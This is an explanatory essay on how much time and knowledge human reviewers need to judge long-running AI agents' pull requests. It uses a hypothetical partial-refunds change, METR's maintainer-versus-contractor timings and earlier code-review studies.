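# The cost of acquiring context when people review long AI agent work

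## What must a reviewer know before judging an agent's work?

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line to work towards a goal set by a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that agents make plans, remember details and act with much less help from people than earlier systems needed. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. That reviewer needs to understand the project, and reviewers differ in how much they already know about it. Programming is the clearest example because programmers routinely checked each other's work long before agents arrived.

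A software project is stored in a repository. The *Repositories documentation* of GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, defines one as the project's code and files together with each file's revision history. Contributors usually work on a separate copy, called a branch. When they finish, they open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge their changes into the project. Code review happens between the proposal and the merge. Google describes it as a process in which someone other than the author reviews the code, often before it enters the codebase. Maintainers are the people who regularly work on a repository and decide what goes into it.

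An agent can take the contributor's place. GitHub's agent researches a repository, writes a plan, edits files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. Its sessions stop after 59 minutes, but Amazon describes Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's 2026 model, as running for days on coding work without intervention. The payment processor Stripe has used the same model in a codebase of 50 million lines, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Nobody can approve every step of a run like that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore recommends human decisions at set points, including the review of work in batches, and a pull request is one such point.

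In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online shop's payments system can refund a purchase only in full, and a manager asks an agent to add partial refunds. The agent works for a day and submits a pull request that changes 30 files, including the refund logic, a database table, the screen that support staff use, the emailed receipts and many tests. All the tests pass, and a reviewer opens the pull request.

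### What the pull request leaves out

According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, a reviewer sees a description and discussion, the history of the branch, the results of automated tests, and the "diff", which shows every line the change adds or removes. Nearly all of this is about the change itself, but whether the shop can safely use the change depends in large part on the rest of the project.

A reviewer first needs to know the purpose of the task. Suppose the finance department wants partial refunds for damaged goods and expects the shop to return sales tax in proportion. A change that refunds part of the price but none of the tax could be well written and fully tested but still wrong. One reviewer in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) asked, "what are we trying to solve here, really?" Reviewers at that company often checked the issue tracker, the team's list of tasks and faults, to find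 out. If the manager wrote only "add partial refunds" there, the reviewer has to ask someone about the tax or already know.

A reviewer must also know the project's conventions. The shop's programmers store every amount of money as a whole number of cents, because decimal fractions cause rounding errors, but nobody wrote this down. The agent followed the convention in most places but stored one new amount as a decimal. Nothing in the diff looks odd, since decimals are valid code. Drawing on earlier research, Farrag (2026) explains in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many conventions are unwritten and emerge within a codebase, so a person can infer them only from a view of the whole.

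The project may also contain code that the agent should have reused. The shop, for example, already has a function that divides an amount between several items without losing a cent. The agent never opened that file and wrote its own version, which rounds slightly differently. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* calls this failure "code reuse blindness" and advises a quick search for every new helper function. The advice is sound, but a search works best for someone who can guess the existing function's name. In a real example from Farrag, an agent had changed some documentation in Phoenix, an Arize AI repository, and a reviewer replied that a different function was the more common choice for the job. That function was defined in a file outside the pull request.

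Other code may depend on the files the agent edited. A separate program adds up the shop's refunds for the accountants every night, and it assumes that each payment has at most one refund. Partial refunds break that assumption. The program is not among the 30 files, but it is part of the change's footprint, which is the edited files plus the code whose behaviour depends on them. Review software gives limited help in finding such connections. *CG-Diff* (2026) relays one suspected reason: analysis tools work on the whole codebase rather than a single change, while review tools don't show the relationships between pieces of code that a reviewer would need.

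Past decisions are the hardest to see. Two years ago a bank's system responded slowly, so the shop's software sent the same refunds again and some customers were paid twice. Since then the refund code has waited for the bank's confirmation before retrying. To a newcomer the wait looks like a pointless delay, and the agent removed it while tidying up. GitHub warns reviewers that a coding agent lacks context about a team's incident history, its lore about unusual cases, and operational constraints that aren't recorded in the repository. A human newcomer lacks much of the same context. *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, by Levy and Feitelson, makes the more general point that understanding a system includes understanding things outside the code, such as the reasons for its design.

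A log of the agent's session would show that the agent deleted the wait, and perhaps its stated reason. But the nightly program would not appear in the log, because the agent never came across it.

How much of this context a reviewer needs depends on the change. To check a corrected spelling mistake on a receipt, a reviewer needs almost none of it. Good tests also reduce how much a reviewer needs to know. If someone had written a test that sent two refunds for one payment through the nightly program, the failure would have appeared on the pull request page, and the reviewer would not have needed to know that the program existed.

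### Two kinds of time

The reviewer's time is split between context acquisition and examination. Context acquisition is learning what a project does, how it is built and why, as far as the review requires. Examination is checking the work itself once the reviewer understands its setting. The reviewer acquires context by reading the tracker entry, discovering that the shop counts in whole cents and working out what the nightly program does. Noticing the stray decimal and concluding that the accountants' totals will now be wrong are both part of examination.

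In practice, reviewers alternate between acquiring context and checking the work. A reviewer may check ten files, find something puzzling in the eleventh, and spend half an hour learning about bank confirmations. *Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of experienced reviewers, describes a context-building phase followed by code inspection. These phases resemble the split used here but don't quite match it, because reviewers keep learning about the system during inspection by exploring the surrounding code or running the program. That learning is also context acquisition, so timing only the opening phase would underestimate how long reviewers spend on it.

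Few organisations measure review time even that closely. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual measures, which are the times from publication of a change to the first response, to acceptance and to merging. These include time when nobody is reviewing, so a pull request that waits until Monday looks slow even if the review took ten minutes. Meta (2022) came closer to measuring actual effort with "Eyeball Time", the total time that reviewers spend looking at a change, but this doesn't separate learning the context from checking the work. Separating them would be difficult even with perfect logs, because someone reading the refund code may be learning how refunds work or checking whether the agent broke them, and often does both at once.

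The cost is also hidden because people who know a project learned about it before the review, so better logging of reviews would not reveal it. Their employer paid for that learning but recorded it as planning, programming or repair. The maintainer who reviews the partial refunds, for example, may have helped to clean up after the double payments and sat in the meeting where finance explained the tax rule. According to Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, reviewers who helped to write the task description, or who agreed on a solution with the author beforehand, have less context to build when the review begins. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that review itself used to supply some of this knowledge, since teams learned how a system fitted together by reading each other's changes. The time a maintainer spends on a quick review therefore understates its full cost. The review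 also relies on knowledge that somebody has to maintain, and that knowledge may decline if agents write most of the code, a condition some writers call cognitive debt.

### Familiarity, skill and access

The claim that experts review quickly and novices slowly is ambiguous, because "expert" can mean at least three things. Familiarity is knowledge of a particular project. Skill is general professional ability, which a programmer carries from job to job. Access is the ability to get information, through permission to open the tracker and the incident reports and through a colleague who answers questions.

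A reviewer can easily have some of these without the others. An engineer with twenty years of experience who joined the shop this morning has skill and access but no familiarity. A recent graduate who has worked on refunds for eight months knows about the cents and the nightly program, but he may miss a subtle programming error that the engineer would catch. A maintainer who left the company last spring still remembers the double payments but can no longer open the report on them. An outside contractor may have skill but neither access nor familiarity.

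Google's code review process separates general programming skill from knowledge of a particular part of the codebase. One engineer checks that a change is correct and comprehensible. An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language, which Google calls "readability", must approve the style. The qualification certifies something close to general skill, while ownership indicates local knowledge, since an owner might be a team's technical lead or another engineer with expertise in that part of the codebase. In most reviews one person fills all three roles, which suggests why research has trouble separating the kinds of knowledge involved. The people who know a project best are often its most senior programmers, who also have access to its systems.

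Contractors show the opposite combination because they have expertise but lack context. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt tasks so that it can express the length of each task in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares baseliners to a new hire or a freelancer rather than to someone who already knows the project, and warns that their times probably overstate what a professional would need for equivalent work in a regular job.

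Reviewers may lack skill, access or familiarity with the project, and each problem has a different remedy. If reviews go badly because reviewers lack skill, the company should hire better programmers. If they lack access, changing their permissions may take an afternoon. Gaining familiarity takes time on the project, unless a document or tool can substitute for it. A study that compares a project's maintainers with university students cannot show which remedy would work, because the two groups differ in all three respects.

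Familiarity is hard to isolate completely, even in a careful study. Skilled people probably learn a new project faster, and people can learn only from the material they have access to. Matching two groups on programming ability may not be enough, because understanding a whole system takes different skills from programming, as Levy and Feitelson argue.

### More hours or worse judgement

The strong claim about context is that reviewers who are unfamiliar with the work spend more than half of their review time rebuilding context and the rest examining the work.

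Suppose that examining the partial refunds takes two hours, whoever does it. If the strong claim is true, an outsider must spend more than two further hours on context, so the outsider's review takes over twice as long as that of a maintainer who needs no new context. Maintainers seldom start with everything they need, however. If the maintainer spends half an hour refreshing her memory, her review takes two and a half hours, and an outsider who needs just over four hours takes only about 1.6 times as long. The strong claim can therefore be true even when the outsider takes less than twice as long as the maintainer.

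All of this assumes that the outsider rebuilds the context, but outsiders may mostly skip that step and judge less reliably. The reviewer could open the 30 files, find tidy code and passing tests, ask for a clearer variable name and approve the change after forty minutes. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues describe similar "shallow" reviews, in which the reviewer understands the change only superficially and relies on outside signals such as sufficient tests or the other reviewers' expertise. When Meta set out to speed up reviews, it adopted Eyeball Time as a safeguard against "rubber-stamping", or approving changes too quickly. Agents may make shallow reviews more tempting, since they produce code that looks complete and often write the tests as well. In the shop's case, the agent wrote tests for partial refunds but none for the nightly program, so the passing tests don't check the accountants'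 totals.

Under this second hypothesis, the missing context adds no time to the review. The harm to the shop comes later, when the accountants find the discrepancy or a slow day at the bank leads the shop to send customers their money twice. Judged by review hours alone, the outsider would look more efficient than the maintainer, who spent two and a half hours and rejected the change.

Both hypotheses can be true, of different reviewers or of the same one. An outsider might spend an hour on context, learn about the whole cents and the tax rule, and run out of time or patience before reaching the bank confirmations. The outsider would then have taken longer than a maintainer on those two points and still produced a less reliable review. Whether missing context mainly slows a review or makes it less reliable probably depends on the deadline, who answers for mistakes, and whether the reviewer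 has any idea what is missing. The last factor is a problem for the strong claim, because reviewers can set out to rebuild only the context they know they lack, and nothing on the pull request page would prompt an outsider to ask about a program that runs at night.

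## How much slower are outsiders than maintainers on the same task?

The most direct way to measure the effect of missing context is to time someone who knows the project and someone who doesn't on the same task. METR did this in a very small side experiment within its research on AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve the same problems. METR timed people doing the work rather than reviewing it, so the results bear on review only indirectly, but they are still useful because direct comparisons of this kind are rare.

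### Five issues from METR's own code

METR took the tasks from five recent issues (entries in a project's issue tracker) in an internal repository. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the same paper, says the repository was METR's own and the issues were real work by its staff. METR was also testing AI models on the issues, so it chose ones whose solutions could not have been in the models' training data. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so METR split it, making six tasks in total.

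METR recorded how long maintainers spent on issues in its repository and asked skilled outside baseliners who were unfamiliar with the code to attempt the same issues. METR's baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

Maintainers then graded the submissions by hand, as they would pull requests. A change scored 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor corrections before merging, 0.75 if it had small blemishes but was ready to merge anyway, and 1 if it was ready to merge as it stood.

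| Issue | Maintainer | Baseliner | Baseliner's score | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a plotting step stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| 8: a statistical procedure does not reweight runs | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| 9, first part | 235 min | no baseline | – | – | – |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant of the task) | 1 | 13.8 | 64 min |
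| 10 | 20 min | no baseline | – | – | – |
| 11: add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

Only four of the six tasks have times for both maintainers and outsiders. The only long task, which took a maintainer almost four hours, has no outsider time, and one of the four comparisons involves a slightly different version of the task.

The baseliner's fix for issue 8 was not good enough to merge, so the 113 minutes are a minimum for what an outsider of that kind would need. Kwa and colleagues use this issue to show how much context can help. Its description is a short title and a one-sentence report that the "hierarchical bootstrapping" does not reweight runs. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times. A maintainer would probably know which weights the sentence referred to and where the procedure was, while an outsider had to work out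 both. The missing context seems to be why this outsider took more than five times as long as the maintainer and produced a worse result.

The maintainers' times may also exclude part of the diagnosis, since anyone who noticed an issue and then fixed it had begun diagnosing it before the clock started.

The gap between outsiders and maintainers could be smaller or larger for review than for these tasks. A pull request shows reviewers which lines changed, while the contractors had to find the right lines themselves. But reviewers also have to think about what the change might break elsewhere, which someone adding comments to ten files can mostly ignore. METR also timed people scoring the submissions, which is much closer to review, and the contractors' disadvantage was smaller there.

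### A fixed cost or a multiplier

METR summarizes the ratio of outsiders' times to maintainers' times as "5-18x". The outsiders took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, an average of 80 minutes. These differences are surprisingly even, given that the ratios vary more than threefold. Perhaps an outsider needs a bit over an hour to get the code running and find the relevant part of it, and then works at about the maintainer's speed.

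Outsiders may need a fixed amount of extra time or a multiple of the maintainers' time, and the difference matters far more for a long task than for a five-minute fix. The table below shows both possibilities for tasks of different lengths. The multiplier is 12.4, the geometric mean of the four ratios (an average suited to ratios).

| Maintainer's time | Outsider's time, fixed cost of 80 minutes | Outsider's time, multiplier of 12.4 |
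|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours 8 minutes |
| 235 minutes | 5 hours 15 minutes | about 49 hours |
| 8 hours | 9 hours 20 minutes | about 99 hours |

If the cost of acquiring context is fixed, an outsider given an eight-hour task finishes an hour and twenty minutes after the maintainer. If it multiplies the maintainer's time, the outsider needs about two and a half working weeks, and the four ratios give a range of 45 to 149 hours.

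The two readings also have different consequences for the strong claim that outsiders spend more than half their time on context. Assume that all their extra time goes to acquiring context. If outsiders take a fixed 80 minutes longer, context takes up more than half their time on any task that a maintainer finishes in under 80 minutes, but only a seventh on one that takes a maintainer eight hours. If they instead take 12.4 times as long, context takes up over 90% of their time on tasks of any length. So if the extra time is fixed and review works the same way, the strong claim could be true of small pull requests and false of the long agent runs that cause the most worry, though four pairs of numbers are thin evidence for that conclusion.

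The four pairs favour a fixed amount of extra time over a multiplier. The multiplier predicts over four hours for issue 8, but the baseliner stopped after less than two. The multiplier would fit only if the "minor changes" still missing from that submission would have taken about two more hours.

These four issues can't show whether outsiders need a fixed amount of extra time, a multiple of the maintainer's time, or both. Three of the four maintainer times are five minutes, so there are only two task lengths to compare, and a straight line passes through any two points. A combination of a fixed 70 minutes and about 2.1 outsider minutes for every maintainer minute fits just as well. It reproduces the average of the five-minute issues and the result for issue 8, and it predicts about 18 hours for the eight-hour task.

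The ratios are also sensitive to small errors in the maintainer's time, because it is only five minutes. If she actually spent three minutes on issue 1, the ratio rises from 16 to 27, and if she spent seven, it falls below 12. In both cases, the difference in minutes changes by only two.

Each of the four issues has only one baseliner, so the times also reflect variation between people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how sensitive METR's main results are to its human times, and found that an error as large as the spread between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the contractor on issue 8 was unusually fast or slow by that much, a typical contractor might need from 49 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes, a range that includes both predictions for the issue.

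A contractor baseline for the 235-minute task would have helped far more than one for another five-minute fix. The contractor would need a little over five hours if outsiders take a fixed amount of extra time, but about 49 hours if they take a fixed multiple of the maintainer's time. METR paid for up to eight hours on its standard tasks, so under a similar limit the contractor would have finished comfortably in the first case and run out of time in the second.

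A separate check in the same paper somewhat supports the idea that unfamiliarity with the code adds a fixed amount of time to a task. SWE-bench Verified is a set of coding tasks from large open-source projects such as Django. Its annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners tried six of the tasks. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. The short tasks took a geometric mean of 33 minutes, against METR's representative estimate of 3.9. The long ones averaged 132 minutes, against an estimate of 120. If outsiders were always slower by the same factor, the long tasks would have taken about 17 hours each.

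This comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets actual times against annotators' estimates, and no maintainer did the work. The 3.9-minute figure is the geometric midpoint of a range from 1 to 15 minutes, so the true overrun on the short tasks could be much less than eightfold. The annotators may also have underestimated the time needed for small fixes in particular.

Results from AI models offer weaker evidence that people spend a fixed amount of time getting into a task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the difficulty of a task for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fixed setup time could explain the flat range. If people spend much of a 20-minute attempt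 reading and setting up, the total time is a poor measure of how hard the task itself was. Other things could explain it too, so this result is only a reason to take the possibility seriously.

### What the baseliners spent their time on

Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They describe this as a fixed overhead unrelated to the difficulty of the task.

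Reading instructions takes between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes on a ten-minute task, while the gap between outsiders and maintainers on METR's internal issues was around 80 minutes. Unless the procedure for those issues was much more awkward, reading instructions explains very little of the gap.

Another observation from the recordings fits a multiplier better. METR designed its standard tasks to need little context, yet the contractors still spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (a way of redirecting network traffic). If that share is the same for long and short tasks, the time lost grows with the length of the task. Some of the missing knowledge is general skill rather than familiarity with the project, since someone who has forgotten how port forwarding works has to look it up wherever they are working.

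Kwa and colleagues call this a small survey, and their percentages are rough. Still, the recordings suggest that the same person can face both fixed and proportional delays in one afternoon, which makes the mixture described above more plausible than a purely fixed or purely proportional delay.

### Why the maintainers were faster

The AI researcher Samuel Albanie offered the most developed explanation of the gap in an online comment on METR's paper. He treats the gap as roughly tenfold and attributes most of it to the "amortized cost of onboarding". The maintainers had already spent a good deal of time learning the code, the tools, past problems and the discussions around them. That knowledge helps them with each new issue, so the time they spent learning is spread over many tasks. The contractors had to do their onboarding during the timed task.

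Kwa and colleagues describe the same advantage from the maintainer's side. A maintainer fixing a bug can guess its cause from earlier bugs, find the relevant code quickly and judge whether the organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. The task description doesn't include the knowledge needed to do this, and most outside experts don't have it.

Albanie's explanation fits a fixed amount of extra time better than the tenfold ratio he gives. People don't have to relearn a repository every hour they work in it, so onboarding should take up a smaller share of a longer task. But if a task keeps leading into new parts of the code, the learning could continue for as long as the work does.

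Issue 11 is the best evidence for Albanie's view. It required only simple comments in ten files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, while the baseliner took 93 minutes and still left small flaws. Programming talent seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. Maintainers can write the comments quickly because they already know what each file does, while an outsider presumably has to read the files first.

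Part of the gap came from knowledge of tools rather than knowledge of the project. The paper quotes baseliners asking "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC is a program that tracks data and the steps that process it, and the error message in issue 1 comes from one of those steps. A contractor who had used DVC at a previous job would already have known what it was. The times don't show how much of the gap came from each kind of knowledge, because learning a tool, like learning a project, happens once and would add a fixed amount of time.

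Albanie concedes in a footnote that METR's employees may be better at such tasks because METR selected them for that kind of ability. This is plausible, since METR wrote in a January 2026 note that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than its baseliners. But someone who works twice as fast should save ten minutes on a 20-minute task and four hours on an eight-hour one. If selection were the main cause, the differences in the table should grow with task length much more than they do. Selection probably contributed, but four pairs are too few to show how much.

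Pay is the most awkward rival explanation. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that contractors on METR's main set of tasks earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and that only the fastest person on each task won the bonus for speed. An average contractor could therefore earn more by working slowly. If METR paid for the internal issues in the same way, some of the 80 minutes may come from contractors working slowly to earn more.

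However, Kwa and colleagues think their payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so they could move to tasks where they expected to earn more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of METR's standard tasks, adds that METR averaged only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. This second bias doesn't affect the table above, because METR included the unsuccessful attempt at issue 8. Although Witkin criticizes the pay, he takes the gap between METR's maintainers and its contractors as a sign that the contractors lacked expertise.

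A fairly easy way to tell these explanations apart is to give the same contractors a second and then a third issue in the same repository. If onboarding is the main cause, the gap should shrink quickly. It should also shrink if the problem was an unfamiliar tool, but an experimenter could rule that out by making sure the contractors already know the tools. If the gap comes from talent or slow working, it would stay about the same. Albanie asked for a study comparing time spent on onboarding with time spent on the task, and repeated issues would be one way to run it.

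### Whose hours a time horizon counts

METR uses its baseliners' times to estimate an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which it expects the agent to succeed half the time. The side experiment showed that this length depends heavily on which human does the task.

METR gave its internal issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all models from 2024. They did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. In about 30 attempts, none of them completed the ten-file commenting job that took a maintainer five minutes. These scores are out of date. According to METR's November 2026 figures, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

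METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's everyday work, because its baseliners are closer to new hires than to experienced staff. On issues like those in METR's repository, eight contractor hours would correspond to 6 hours 40 minutes of a maintainer's time if outsiders need a fixed amount of extra time, and to about 39 minutes if they take 12.4 times as long. METR's standard tasks need less context, so the difference should be smaller there. Even so, if "a week's work" by an agent is measured in an outsider's time, the maintainer who reviews it might have done the job in much less.

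More recent times for outsiders and maintainers on the same task are hard to find. METR (2025) used 18 issues from two large open-source repositories to compare two ways of scoring AI agents, not to time outsiders. The issues had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours, and they would suit a timing study well. On an issue of average length, an outsider should need about 2 hours 40 minutes if acquiring context adds a fixed amount of time, and about 16 hours if it multiplies the maintainer's time. Timing even a handful of contractors could reveal a difference that large.

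METR has no human completion times for most of the longer tasks in its standard collection, according to its January 2026 note. Faisal describes the tasks added in November as "estimated" to take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, describes these capabilities in its full title as also "getting harder to measure".

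Recruiting people is also becoming difficult. METR (2026) began a new study of developers' productivity in August 2025 and found that a growing number declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Anyone repeating the experiment on internal issues would face the same reluctance and might have to let both maintainers and contractors use AI. An assistant that can explain a repository might help the contractors more, and the new gap would then not be comparable with METR's 80 minutes.

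## What does unfamiliarity do to review itself?

METR's contractors took longer than its maintainers both to fix issues and to score finished solutions. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took an average of 8 minutes to score each attempt by an AI model, while maintainers took 3.5. Maintainers also scored more consistently, with a correlation of 88% to 91% between their scores, compared with 50% to 60% between contractors' scores.

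A correlation measures how closely two people's scores rise and fall together. At 100% they do so perfectly, and at zero there is no such pattern. The contractors' 50% correlation therefore doesn't mean that they gave different scores on half the submissions.

### Slower and less consistent

The contractors spent some extra time and their scores still varied widely, which suggests that they acquired part of the context and guessed at the rest. If they had learned everything the maintainers knew about the code, their scores should have been about as consistent as the maintainers' scores. The learning should also have taken much longer than 4.5 minutes, since contractors who fixed issues needed about 80 minutes more than maintainers. If they had learned nothing and judged each submission at face value, they should have finished about as quickly as the maintainers.

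This could happen, for example, when the job is to add comments to ten files. Any programmer can see whether each file has a comment, but a reviewer has to know what the file does to tell whether the comment is correct. One contractor might read the file to find out, while another might assume the comment is correct.

The averages per attempt may understate how long contractors spent learning the context. Three AI models made 107 attempts at METR's six tasks, with at least 15 attempts at each. Someone who scored every attempt at one task would have needed to learn its context only once. Over 15 attempts, an extra 4.5 minutes each adds up to about 68 minutes, close to the extra time contractors needed to fix an issue. Kwa and colleagues don't say how they divided up the scoring. If each contractor scored a whole batch, the contractors may have spent an hour getting to know each issue and still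 disagreed about the results, which would be a worse sign for outside reviewers than disagreement after a few hurried minutes.

Many of the submissions were also poor. On three of the six tasks, every attempt by every model scored zero, and a reviewer needs little context to reject code that plainly doesn't work. A 2026 agent is more likely to submit plausible code, which takes longer to judge and makes a reviewer's missing context more likely to matter.

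Some of the maintainers who did the scoring may already have known what a correct solution looked like, because METR had timed maintainers fixing the same issues. The gap may therefore reflect knowledge of the task as well as the project. Differences in general skill probably contributed too.

### What consistent scores show about accuracy

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If two of the shop's maintainers have forgotten the nightly program that adds up refunds, they will both approve the agent's change. An outsider who happens to find the program will disagree with them and be right. METR had no answer key for the submissions, so its correlations can't show directly that maintainers judged better.

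Disagreement does limit accuracy, though, because two people who give the same submission different scores can't both be right. To calculate this limit, suppose that each score is the submission's true quality plus an error, and that reviewers' errors are equally large on average and unrelated to one another or to the true quality. The correlation between one reviewer's scores and the true quality is then the square root of the correlation between two reviewers' scores, which gives 0.71 to 0.77 for contractors and 0.94 to 0.95 for maintainers.

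The same model allows a comparison of the time contractors and maintainers need to reach equal consistency. Averaging several people's scores cancels out some of their errors. If r is the correlation between two contractors' scores and R is the correlation between two maintainers' scores, the average score of R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)] contractors is as consistent as one maintainer's score. The expression is a form of the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test needs to be. With the midpoints of METR's ranges, it gives about seven contractors.

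| | Contractors | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per submission | 8 min | 3.5 min |
| Correlation between two scorers | 0.50–0.60 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Correlation with true quality, under the model | 0.71–0.77 | 0.94–0.95 |
| People needed for a maintainer's consistency | 5–10 | 1 |
| Their combined time | 40–80 min | 3.5 min |

A contractor's review takes 2.3 times as long as a maintainer's, but contractors would need roughly 11 to 23 times as long to be equally consistent. That is similar to the gap in fixing the issues, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The calculation is only a thought experiment, but it shows that review time alone can greatly understate the effect of unfamiliarity.

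The model also overstates how much averaging helps outsiders, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If seven outsiders all fail to learn why the shop waits for the bank's confirmation, all seven may approve a change that removes the wait. Maintainers can share mistakes too, such as a preference they picked up from one another. Shared mistakes raise the correlation between their scores without making the scores more accurate.

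### Maintainers disagree too

METR's repository belonged to one small organisation, whose staff could easily have discussed what good code looks like. Maintainers of larger projects may be less consistent. In a study METR published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents and 47 by people, without being told which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human pull requests, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, or about 32.

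Some of these rejections have innocent explanations. The changes were old, the projects' standards may have shifted since, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. Most of the disagreement also seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average.

The 68% is an acceptance rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 88% to 91% correlation from METR's own repository. It does show that someone can know a project well and still reject a change the project once accepted. So if a study found that outsiders disagreed with maintainers on a third of changes, that alone wouldn't show that missing context was the cause. The study would also have to measure how often maintainers disagree with each other.

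METR's study had no outside reviewers. METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took, so a repeat study with contractors reviewing the same 343 pull requests could compare the two groups' review times and judgements.

The study also shows the danger of relying on tests, as reviewers without much context tend to do. After METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, it found that maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, and others broke code elsewhere or ignored the project's standards. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may well be different for current ones.

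### How familiarity changes a review

Research from before coding agents helps explain why outsiders might be slower and less reliable. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by type and surveyed 873 programmers. They hadn't planned to ask about understanding, but it emerged from the interviews as the main difficulty of review. They could trace every complaint about a lack of time to the effort of understanding a change.

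In the survey, 91% of respondents said that files they didn't know took longer to review. 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper, more detailed and more likely to catch subtle defects. One developer said that unknown code takes a lot longer to understand, "but even then understanding isn't very deep."

The 91% figure doesn't show how much longer unfamiliar files take to review, because the survey asked only whether they take longer. The observations are slightly more informative. Reviewers who began with the written description of the change took noticeably longer to make their first comment than those who went straight to a particular file. File owners often didn't read the description.

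Some reviewers admitted to Bacchelli and Bird that in code outside their own area they look for obvious bugs, such as mistakes in handling errors. Only about one comment in eight concerned a defect, and most of those defects were small logic errors. Programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. An outsider reviewing the partial refunds could therefore leave a dozen sensible comments about names and formatting but miss that the shop now returns the wrong amount of tax, and the manager couldn't detect the mistake from the number of comments.

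Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, sorted 900 review comments from three large open-source projects and identified seven broad kinds of information that reviewers need. For example, reviewers need to know where the project uses the methods and variables that a change declares or modifies. In the shop, checking this could lead a reviewer from the refund code to the nightly program. But reviewers can ask only about gaps they notice, so the comments probably understate how much context outsiders lack.

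Reviewers seem to improve with time in an organisation. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird asked seven Microsoft developers to rate review comments on their own code, then used what they learned to train a program to identify useful comments. They applied it to 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. The proportion of useful comments rose sharply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off.

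The study measured experience from when the reviewer joined Microsoft, not from when they joined the project. An engineer who moves to a new team in her fifth year counts as experienced, even though she knows little about that team's code. In their first year, reviewers learn the company's tools as well as the project and, if they are recent graduates, a good deal about programming. The rise therefore reflects both greater familiarity with the project and greater general skill.

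The developers didn't count questions that reviewers asked to understand the code as useful comments, because the answers helped the reviewer without improving the change. A newcomer who asks why refunds wait for the bank therefore lowers her own proportion of useful comments, although she is acquiring the context that the review requires. Part of the first-year rise may come from people asking fewer questions rather than judging better. Bosu and colleagues also found that the proportion of useful comments falls as a change includes more files, which is a bad sign for the large changes that agents can produce.

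The damage from a poor review may appear only after release. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research linking reviewers' expertise to software quality after release. That quality is closer to what a company cares about than the number of review comments, but the link is only an association. A neglected part of a system may lack expert reviewers and also have careless authors, old code and few tests, any of which could cause defects.

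### Reviewing code that agents wrote

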